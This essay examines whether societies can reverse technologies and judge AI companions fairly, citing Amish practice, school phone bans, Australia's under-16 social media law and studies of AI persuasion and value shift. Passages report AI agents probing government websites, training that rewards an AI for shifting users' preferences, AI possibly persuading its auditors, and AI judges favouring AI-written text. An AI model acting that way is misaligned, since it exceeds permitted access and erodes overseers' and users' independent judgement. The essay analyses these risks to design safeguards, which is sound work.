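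Each Amish church district, usually a few dozen families, decides for itself which technologies to allow. Its ordained leaders, all men, guide the discussion, and its baptised men and women normally reaffirm the rules twice a year before communion. Some districts therefore accept battery-powered tools that others forbid. Before deciding, members can see how a device has affected their non-Amish neighbours, who try almost everything first.

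The Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, tried home telephones and turned back, as the historian of communication Diane Zimmerman Umble describes in *Holding the Line* (1996). Some families had telephones in their homes in the first years of the twentieth century. By about 1910 the church had ruled against home telephones, and the dispute contributed to a split in which some members left. Amish groups later allowed shared telephones in small buildings away from the house, so that people could call a doctor, for instance, without letting the telephone replace visits.

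The Amish could reverse the decision partly because they made it early, before telephones had reached most households, when everyone involved could still compare a telephone call with a visit. But some members left over it, presumably those who valued the telephone most. Because the Amish baptise adults, someone who disagrees with the rules can decline to join, so the people who judge each new device mostly share the old values. In the trial calculation, *q* is low because the judges have barely changed, but they may also refuse many things that would have been good for some members.

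A country can't choose its citizens in this way, and it would be wrong to try. But it could copy the practice of having outsiders judge, for example by letting a panel from towns without companions assess the towns that had them. If that brought *q* down from 0.9 to 0.3, the trial would be worth 6 instead of −12. The panel would judge by the earlier values. The Amish want this, but a voter who gives weight to later values might not.

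Even the Amish find it hard to keep to their limits on technology. For *Amish Workarounds*, Ems interviewed Amish business owners in northern Indiana, who built complicated devices that let them compete while following shared religious rules. They said they struggled to reconcile earning a living with their family, community and religious values. Enough workarounds might amount to a gradual drift away from the limits the community set.

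### Phones in schools

Governments are now trying to partly reverse the adoption of phones, which almost everyone has. Education Week (2026) counts at least 37 American states, plus the District of Columbia, that require school districts to ban or restrict them. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studies a strict version, in which students lock their phones in pouches for the school day. It compares schools that adopted pouches at different times, using GPS signals from phones, surveys, test scores and school records.

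The pouches substantially reduced phone use. In the first year, students' well-being fell and disciplinary incidents rose, with suspensions up 16% on average according to Education Week. In later years the disciplinary effect faded and the effect on well-being became positive. Average test scores hardly changed, and there was little evidence of any effect on attendance or online bullying.

A school that had judged the pouches after one year by its students' well-being would have given them up. A short trial of a new technology could likewise measure the upheaval and miss the benefit. If a hurried trial of companions rejected every bad case and half of the good ones, it would be worth only 0.4 × 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 5. The trial has to last long enough for the upheaval to pass, but a longer trial also gives people more time to change.

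The later improvement is ambiguous for the same reason. Students may have been better off without phones, or they may have got used to the rule and come to expect less. A ban, like a technology, can change the people who judge it, so neither supporters of phone bans nor supporters of phones can treat later contentment as proof.

Adults' support for school phone bans has grown quickly. Education Week reports that parents resisted the bans a couple of years ago because they wanted to reach their children in an emergency, but have since come to accept them. In Pew Research Center surveys cited in AM 590 The Answer's *Five Things to Know About Largest Cell Phone Ban Study*, support among American adults for banning phones in class rose from 68% to 74% in less than a year. Students on the whole still oppose the bans, and their resistance seems to have weakened the rules in practice. Silver, Rapaport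 and Polikoff (2026) found in *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* that teenagers' reported phone use at school rose over the 2025–26 school year, even though nearly all schools had some kind of ban. It rose least where the rules were strictest.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia has gone further by requiring large social media platforms, since 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The law does not penalise children or parents. In *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), the online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that the companies had removed access to 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December.

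The first evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), shows a much smaller change in what children do. It surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before the law took effect and again about three months after. The share of children with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The children reported using social media as often as before, and their well-being had not changed. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age.

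*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. The study followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 and compared those just under the age limit with those just over it, who should otherwise be much alike. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, and use did not clearly differ between the two groups at the limit. The study could have missed a moderate effect, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%.

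Children's beliefs about one another changed more than their behavior did. The share who thought that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow. The same beliefs kept American students on TikTok when they would have preferred everyone to leave, so even a law that children can get around might weaken a trap like theirs. eSafety cautions that the shift may instead come from publicity about the law, and three months is too short to know whether it will last.

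It matters who judges. About two thirds of the parents supported the law both before and after it took effect, and on average they thought children should be about 15 before having an account. The children said 13.6. Parents usually want stricter limits than children do, so this gap may not come from social media at all. But nearly all of these parents were adults, or close to it, before Instagram existed, so they can compare their own adolescence with their children's. By the 2040s most parents of teenagers will have grown up with social media, and a country that waited until then would have lost most of the people who can make that comparison.

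The law does not yet show that a society can turn back from a technology, because it only keeps children from having accounts for a few years and leaves the platforms in place for everyone else. Parliament has meanwhile also passed a duty of care that requires online services to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. Jeong and Shin (2026), reporting for the Korean broadcaster SBS, note that the bill also covers chatbots that encourage children to depend on them emotionally in place of other people. That provision reaches AI companions while they are still fairly new, which gives it a better chance of working than a ban that arrives when most children already use the technology.

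### Waiting on purpose

Some philosophers propose a much longer delay. Toby Ord suggested in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then hold a "long reflection", in which people take as long as they need to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything they can't undo. MacAskill, who developed the idea, wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a full long reflection is unlikely but that societies can try to approximate it. The proposal rests on uncertainty about values and the fear that one generation will lock in its mistakes.

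The 2026 calls to slow down AI have a different basis. In September, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to set a pace. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its AI agents probed US government websites, and that it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

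These measures are mainly about safety. A company can end a safety pause when it has built and tested the safeguards, and an outside evaluator can check them. A delay meant to protect people's judgement about values has no such obvious end point. A pause in training also doesn't slow the spread of models already on sale, so a country could stop developing AI while its citizens' values kept changing through the companions they had. Some people have protested when a company withdrew a chatbot model they were attached to.

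A long reflection would require every country to slow the adoption of new technologies as well as research. Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that many small, local choices add up within decades to changes that nobody can reverse, and that preventing this would take an extremely strong authority. Such an authority would itself change how people live and what they value. Supporters of the reflection could accept a weaker version, in which countries delay only the changes that are hardest to undo, but even that would hurt old people who are already waiting for a nurse.

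Values change during a delay anyway. Australians' growing approval of lesbian women using donor sperm, for example, probably owed little to reproductive technology. In the three months after the minimum age took effect, children's ideas of what was normal shifted even though most were still online. If the country put off its vote on companions for thirty years, many voters would be new, and the rest would have changed their minds about many things.

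So a delay can't preserve the present voters' judgement until the evidence arrives, and its supporters need not claim that it can. Ord and MacAskill hope that people's values will change during the reflection, through argument and experience. A delay can still keep the technology people are considering from influencing them while they think. A change of mind that occurred without companions would be better evidence about companions than one that companions had produced. It would still be imperfect evidence, since advertising, rising care costs or a shortage of nurses could also have caused the change.

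### Measuring how far the judges move

Much depends on *q*, the share of bad results that people come to approve, and researchers could estimate something close to it. Before a trial of companions in care homes, they would ask residents, families and voters to write down what would count as failure, such as residents spending less than two hours a day with another person. They would then install companions in some homes for one year and in others for five, and ask residents for their verdict before removing the companions and again a year after. A panel from towns that had never had companions would judge the same homes.

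If residents approved of companions mostly in homes that had met the agreed standard, a trial would be a fairly safe way to decide. If they approved just as much in homes that had failed it, they might have adjusted to a worse life or learned that the standard was wrong. To separate these explanations, the researchers could try giving the panel the residents' reasons along with everything they had measured. If panel members who had never lived with companions came to agree, the residents had probably learned something that others could learn too. If the panel remained unconvinced, someone could still reply that some goods can be recognized only by people who have lived with them, and no trial can rule that out.

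The effect of a trial's length is easier to establish. If residents readily gave companions up after one year but not after five, a country would know roughly how long it could experiment before it could no longer turn back. Australia may provide related evidence sooner. eSafety plans further surveys up to two years after the law took effect, and Barnes and colleagues plan one for December 2026. Children who reach 16 without ever having had an account will be especially worth surveying, because their views on the age limit will show whether people who grow up under a restriction approve of it as much as people who grow up with a technology approve of that technology.

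## Whether people can judge advanced AI independently of it

Cable television may have changed what some villagers in rural India thought about marriage, but people had to work out from experience and from each other whether it had done the village any good. In a country with AI companions, people will use AI to help them judge the companions. Residents will ask the companions whether AI companionship does people any good, officials will use AI to summarise what residents say, and many voters will discuss the question with a chatbot before they vote.

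The value of trying companions out depended on *q*, the share of bad results that people come to approve of. AI could raise *q* by changing what its users care about, persuading them, writing or scoring the evidence, or becoming something they can't bear to lose. There is good evidence that AI persuades people, but much less evidence that it changes their values for long.

### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

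Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot changes which values people prioritize. Two hundred American adults completed three rounds. In each, they read a real request for advice, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when a partner likes the current city, then wrote their advice and answered questions about their own values. In the second round, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text the researchers had put together from the three models' answers. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" that recommended nothing and promoted no values.

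Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted the weight people gave to social values, such as security and care for others, from the weight they gave to personal ones, such as achievement and independence. Compared with the readers, people who had chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal values. That is between a third and a half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another, and roughly as large as the effect of experiments designed to change people's values. The direction was the same for all three chatbots.

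By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference between the groups had nearly disappeared. Ten minutes had not personally transformed anyone. But the shift was present while participants wrote their advice, so if a legislator discussed the companions bill with a chatbot just before voting, the conversation might affect her vote. She probably couldn't tell from her opinion of the chatbot whether it had influenced her, because participants' ratings of the chatbot did not reliably predict whose views had shifted.

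People who chatted also spent a few minutes longer on the dilemma than people who read, so some of the shift may have come from the extra time spent thinking. The dilemmas belonged to strangers, and the experiment took only about half an hour, so it can't show whether the effect would fade with familiarity or build up over many conversations. Rahman and colleagues cite another experiment, in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did shift them for two weeks, while neutral chats made no difference.

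### A million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how people use AI outside experiments. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In the value judgement category, users handed moral questions over to the AI, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive, and accepted a confident verdict. Severe potential for each type of distortion appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common, at 0.076%, which would still mean about 76,000 conversations a day on a service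 with 100 million daily conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it at once. The researchers found no case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements.

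That is weak reassurance, because the method could detect a distorted judgement only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would see nothing to complain about, like the pod people who were pleased to have lost their ambitions. Sharma and colleagues similarly say that people can lose themselves in a relationship for years without noticing. To find such changes, researchers would need to know what users cared about before they started using Claude.

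In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which users had acted or judged against their own values got ratings well below average, probably because many of those users regretted it. The share of conversations with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

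### AI against the debating champions

If a company wanted the country to vote for companions, it could have AI make the case to every voter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system for about 15 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

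The 56 elite human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
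|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as they did | 0 |

Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people from the different groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21p, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7p.

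The last row of the table suggests that AI won because it made more claims. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. AI therefore made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

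These results concern opinions about policies, which can change without any change in values. In the formula for the voter who cares about company and help, the AI would change the scores she gives each care home but not her weights. That is less worrying if the AI's claims are true, because she would be better informed. If they are false, she will vote for a home that she would reject, given her values, if she knew the facts.

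The effect also fades. When the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new decision about giving to charity after four and a half months. A single chat a year before a vote would hardly matter, but people could talk to an AI companion every day, including the day before the vote.

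The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers didn't set out to test how persuasive AI is when it argues in its own favour. People may be warier when it does. But a companion would know the voter well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds mixed evidence on whether such knowledge makes persuasion more effective. One group found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while an earlier study by Hackenburg found only small effects from personalisation.

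### Marking its own work

Most voters will read summaries of the evidence on companions rather than the evidence itself, and AI will write and score more and more of these summaries. In a study reported in 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues asked several language models to choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films, with one option described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the option that a language model had described. People who compared the same descriptions had a weaker preference for the AI-written ones.

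Suppose the country asks an AI system to rank its care homes from their annual reports. Nurses write the reports in homes without AI companions, and the companions write them in the others. Even if the care is equally good, the homes with companions could rank higher because of how their reports are written. Using a different company's model might not help, since the bias toward AI-written text was not limited to models judging their own text. Having the same person write all the reports would probably help more.

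AI companies already use their own models to assess their models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI did. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February, and acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. People outside the company cannot easily tell whether the models gave Claude too much credit or too little. Governments may nonetheless use figures like this to judge how fast AI is advancing.

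Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human labels, and more than 95% of its ratings came within one level of the human's on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that rated every case one level too mild would score 100% on this check while making the problem look smaller than it is. The researchers don't claim precision, and they published their classification instructions so that others could repeat the work on other chatbots.

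### Users who don't want to let go

In August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with a newer one, many users protested. Some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored paying users' access to the old model. The protests show that some people will object to losing a particular AI system, but not how many, since contented or indifferent users had no reason to protest. Some protesters may only have preferred how the old model did their work.

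Sharma and colleagues found similar attachments in the Claude conversations they studied. Users had given Claude a name, an anniversary and a shared history, and some had built filing systems to preserve its "identity" from one conversation to the next. Users were distressed by limits on how long they could talk. In one such group of conversations, more than half included users saying that the relationship was real and not role-play. Severe attachment was rare, though it appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common where users were more attached. This is only a correlation, and lonely people may be both more attached and easier to mislead.

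Users who are attached to their companions are poor judges of whether adopting them was a good idea, because love can make someone glad of a choice that wasn't the best one, as with Harman's fourteen-year-old mother. But people also value attachment, and a follower of Cohen would say that a resident has reason to keep the particular companion he cherishes. By the time a country considers withdrawing companions, attached residents will be among the voters whose present values count, so the principle that protected human carers before adoption will then protect the companions.

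### Tied to the past or rewarded by the future

An AI companion that remembers someone for years must work from some record of what she wants. Its makers could base this record on what she has cared about so far or on what she approves of later. Either choice affects how her values develop.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled the first choice. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. Each person in the model has values *V*, and her assistant has a picture of those values, *M*. *E* stands for the values that would serve her best in the world as it currently is. In its simplest form, the model is

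*V*′ = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

*M*′ = λ(*V* − *M*)

where the prime marks the speed at which something changes. The assistant pulls her towards its picture of her with strength α, while experience pulls her towards *E* with strength *w*. The assistant updates its picture at a rate λ.

Suppose that the world changes at a steady speed *v*. After a while, her values and the assistant's picture of them both move at that speed too, some way behind. The second equation then gives the distance between her and the picture:

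*V* − *M* = *v*/λ

Substituting this into the first equation gives her distance from the world:

*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, α is zero and she trails the world by *v*/*w*, which is 0.04 at the paper's standard settings (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1). An assistant with a pull of 0.1 doubles that distance to 0.08, and one with a pull of 0.5 increases it to 0.24.

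The paper's monotonicity theorem generalises this by showing that the total error grows whenever α grows. The total error is the average of the squared distances by which she and her assistant trail the world, weighted by how much she leaves to the assistant. The distance between her and the assistant, *v*/λ, doesn't depend on α, so neither does how much she uses the assistant, which depends only on that distance. But as α grows, she and the assistant both fall further behind the world. So for any fixed pull above zero, a weaker one would do better.

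The researchers call one result a "trust trap". The user in the model judges the assistant by how closely it matches her. With the standard settings, the distance between them is only 0.02, so she uses it more than 99% of the time. She can't tell from this match that both of them are out of date. In another version of the model, the population's values influence *E*, as voters influence their institutions, and the assistants slow down the whole society as well as the individuals.

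Tomašev and colleagues connect the theorem with Paul and Pettigrew. An assistant that learns only from someone's past choices weighs only her past selves, not her future ones, and it may keep her from experiences that would have changed her. Suppose a woman in rural India had used such an assistant before cable television arrived, when she still thought her husband was entitled to beat her. It would have kept bringing her back to that view.

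The researchers derived their results with Gemini, Google's own model, and then verified them. A reader who doesn't trust Gemini can check the algebra above in a few minutes, which is not true of a rating like Anthropic's. But the algebra doesn't show that the assumptions are right, and the theorem depends heavily on *E*. The mathematical model treats any distance from *E* as a loss. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't distinguish a healthy change from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights, and an assistant tied to the past might protect people from a harmful change. Voters who disagree about companions disagree about whether the values that come with them are an improvement.

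For the same reason, the researchers' remedy is hard to apply. They suggest reducing the assistant's influence when its user falls behind changes in the world, but someone would have to measure how far behind she is, and her own approval is easier to measure.

Using her later approval as the target creates the opposite problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that training methods which ignore changes in people's preferences can reward an AI system for causing such changes, including ones that people wouldn't want. The voter's score for the home that relies on companions rose from 34 to 66 once her weights for company and help had reversed. If the company trains its companions on residents' later scores, it can gain those 32 points by changing her weights, without improving the home. To gain as much while her weights stayed the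 same, it would have to raise the home's score for company from 10 to about 56. If the companions can influence residents at all, the training process will find the easier way, even if nobody at the company intends it.

There is some evidence about how strong this incentive is. Companies train chatbots partly with preference models, which predict which of several replies people would like best. Sharma and colleagues had Claude produce 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, then had a standard preference model pick the best. The replies it picked were about as likely to be disempowering as Claude's replies overall, so this model neither rewarded such influence much nor discouraged it. But the prompts were artificial, and a company that trained directly on users' thumbs-up ratings might get a worse result, since users liked disempowering conversations more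 than average.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when people's preferences can change. They found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious. For example, a rule against influencing anyone would be too cautious because an assistant that followed it could answer almost no questions.

Another approach is to ask how a preference came about. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They argue that people have preferences about how their preferences should form, and that AI should respect these. Someone may be happy to grow fond of opera by listening to it but object to growing fond of it through subliminal messages. They describe an account on which hidden techniques are wrong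 because the person can't understand why she has the resulting preference.

This rules out the worst cases, and a legislature could enforce much of it. But the chatbots in the experiment on value priorities used no hidden technique and still shifted people's priorities in one direction. It is unclear whether those participants could "understand why" their priorities had changed. Influence can also change people's views about what influence is acceptable. A resident who has come to trust a companion's advice may see nothing wrong with letting it shape his tastes.

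### Reasons for confidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have time to judge advanced AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of new methods from the development of products and the spread of those products through society. Products spread only as fast as people and institutions can change, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to reorganise themselves around electricity. If care homes and schools are like factories, AI companions will reach a few of them first, and for a long time we will be able to ask many people who don't have one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that AI will stop improving, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute their argument.

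The argument that slow adoption preserves people's independent judgement is more convincing for institutions than for individuals. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT when it was about three years old. Individuals could start using it without the reorganisation that institutions often need. Slow adoption also means that more children grow up with the technology before the country makes decisions about it, so it preserves people's judgement only if someone asks for their views in the meantime.

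AI can also make people better judges. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that AI could help groups of British people find common ground on divisive questions. The AI read each member's opinion and drafted a statement for the group, and participants generally preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. A country could use something similar to help people debate AI companions, though the organisers would have to ask whether AI should draft the statements when AI is the subject.

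Both experiments depend on the same ability to influence people as Hackenburg's. That ability helps people's judgement when the claims are accurate. In Hackenburg's study, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An official choosing an AI system to inform voters would need to know how accurate its claims were.

The recorded effects are also small or brief. The shift in priorities was gone by the next task, most of the persuasion faded within a year, and severe distortion was rare. This is evidence against the idea that AI has already captured its users' judgement. It is weaker evidence about AI companions, because no study followed the same people through years of daily use. Testing television audiences before and after a single episode would probably also have missed changes in their values that built up over years.

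### Criteria, juries and evaluators

If the country fixes its criteria for failure before it adopts AI companions, no committee can quietly rewrite them later to suit the companions. But people who have never lived with a technology often don't know what to look for. The British commission that studied cars in the 1900s, for example, might have based its criteria on dust. It could help to let later assessors add criteria, require them to publish a reason for dropping any, and keep measuring the old ones. Later voters would still have to decide how much the old criteria matter, but they would know what had changed.

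A panel of people without AI companions can judge them by the earlier standards. The panel shouldn't consist of volunteers, since people who avoid a technology often dislike it. Among the American students asked about TikTok, non-users wanted it gone from their campus more than users did. Choosing members at random, as courts choose jurors, would reduce that bias.

Even a fair panel could lose its independence by reading persuasive AI-written reports. If those reports led it to approve half of the bad cases, the trial in the earlier calculation would be no better than refusing companions outright. Telling the panel that AI wrote the reports probably isn't enough. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labels make AI messages less persuasive. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which most people writing with biased assistants didn't notice the influence, and warnings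 didn't reduce it.

In Hackenburg's experiments, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at their length and speed. This suggests a better rule: a panel could hear every side at the same pace, with the same number of claims, and have someone check each claim beforehand. This would level the contest between AI and human advocates, but the panel could still be swayed, since coached debaters also moved people by almost ten points. It would also sacrifice some of AI's usefulness in quickly telling people a great deal.

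Outside evaluators can study what no panel can see, such as how a company trains its companions and whether it rewards them for later approval. Some AI companies have promised to admit evaluators, but these will mostly check for danger and would need a wider brief to study effects on values. They will also face AI systems more capable than those in the experiments so far. Hackenburg and colleagues list the risk that AI systems with their own aims could persuade their auditors. An evaluator can partly protect herself by relying on records and her own tests rather than on the system's explanations. If she needs another AI system to read the records, she has to know that it isn't biased towards other AI systems.

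Each of these safeguards protects the earlier values better than it helps people learn from the later ones. Someone who thinks that only people who have lived with AI companions can judge them will say that the panel is ignorant and that the criteria only hold the country to its old prejudices. The safeguards can accommodate this view if residents see the panel's findings and reply to them.

### Planted faults

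Researchers could test directly whether using AI distorts people's assessment of it. They would prepare files on AI companions and an unrelated product, such as hearing aids, and hide known faults in both sets, like a misreported accident rate. Some panels would review the files without AI, some with an assistant from the company that made the companions, and some with an assistant from another company.

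Suppose, hypothetically, that panels without AI found 60% of the faults in both the hearing-aid and companion files, while panels with an assistant found 80% of the hearing-aid faults but only 50% of the companion faults. AI would then be helping people's judgement in general but impairing it on the subject of AI. If assisted panels did better on both, the worry about using AI to assess AI would be much weaker, at least for current models. The experiment would need to be repeated with each new generation of models, because a more capable assistant might be better at both finding and concealing faults.

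No one can plant a fault in a set of values, so changes in values need a different kind of study. Researchers would recruit people who hardly use AI, give half of them an AI companion for several years, and regularly ask everyone what matters to them and why. They would then take the companions away for some months and ask again. If the two groups still differed, the companions would have changed people in a way that ten-minute experiments can't detect. If the difference disappeared as quickly as it did in the experiment on value priorities, a country could recover most of its judgement by having people spend some time without AI before they vote. The study needs adults who have not yet lived with AI for years, and there may be fewer of them the longer researchers wait.
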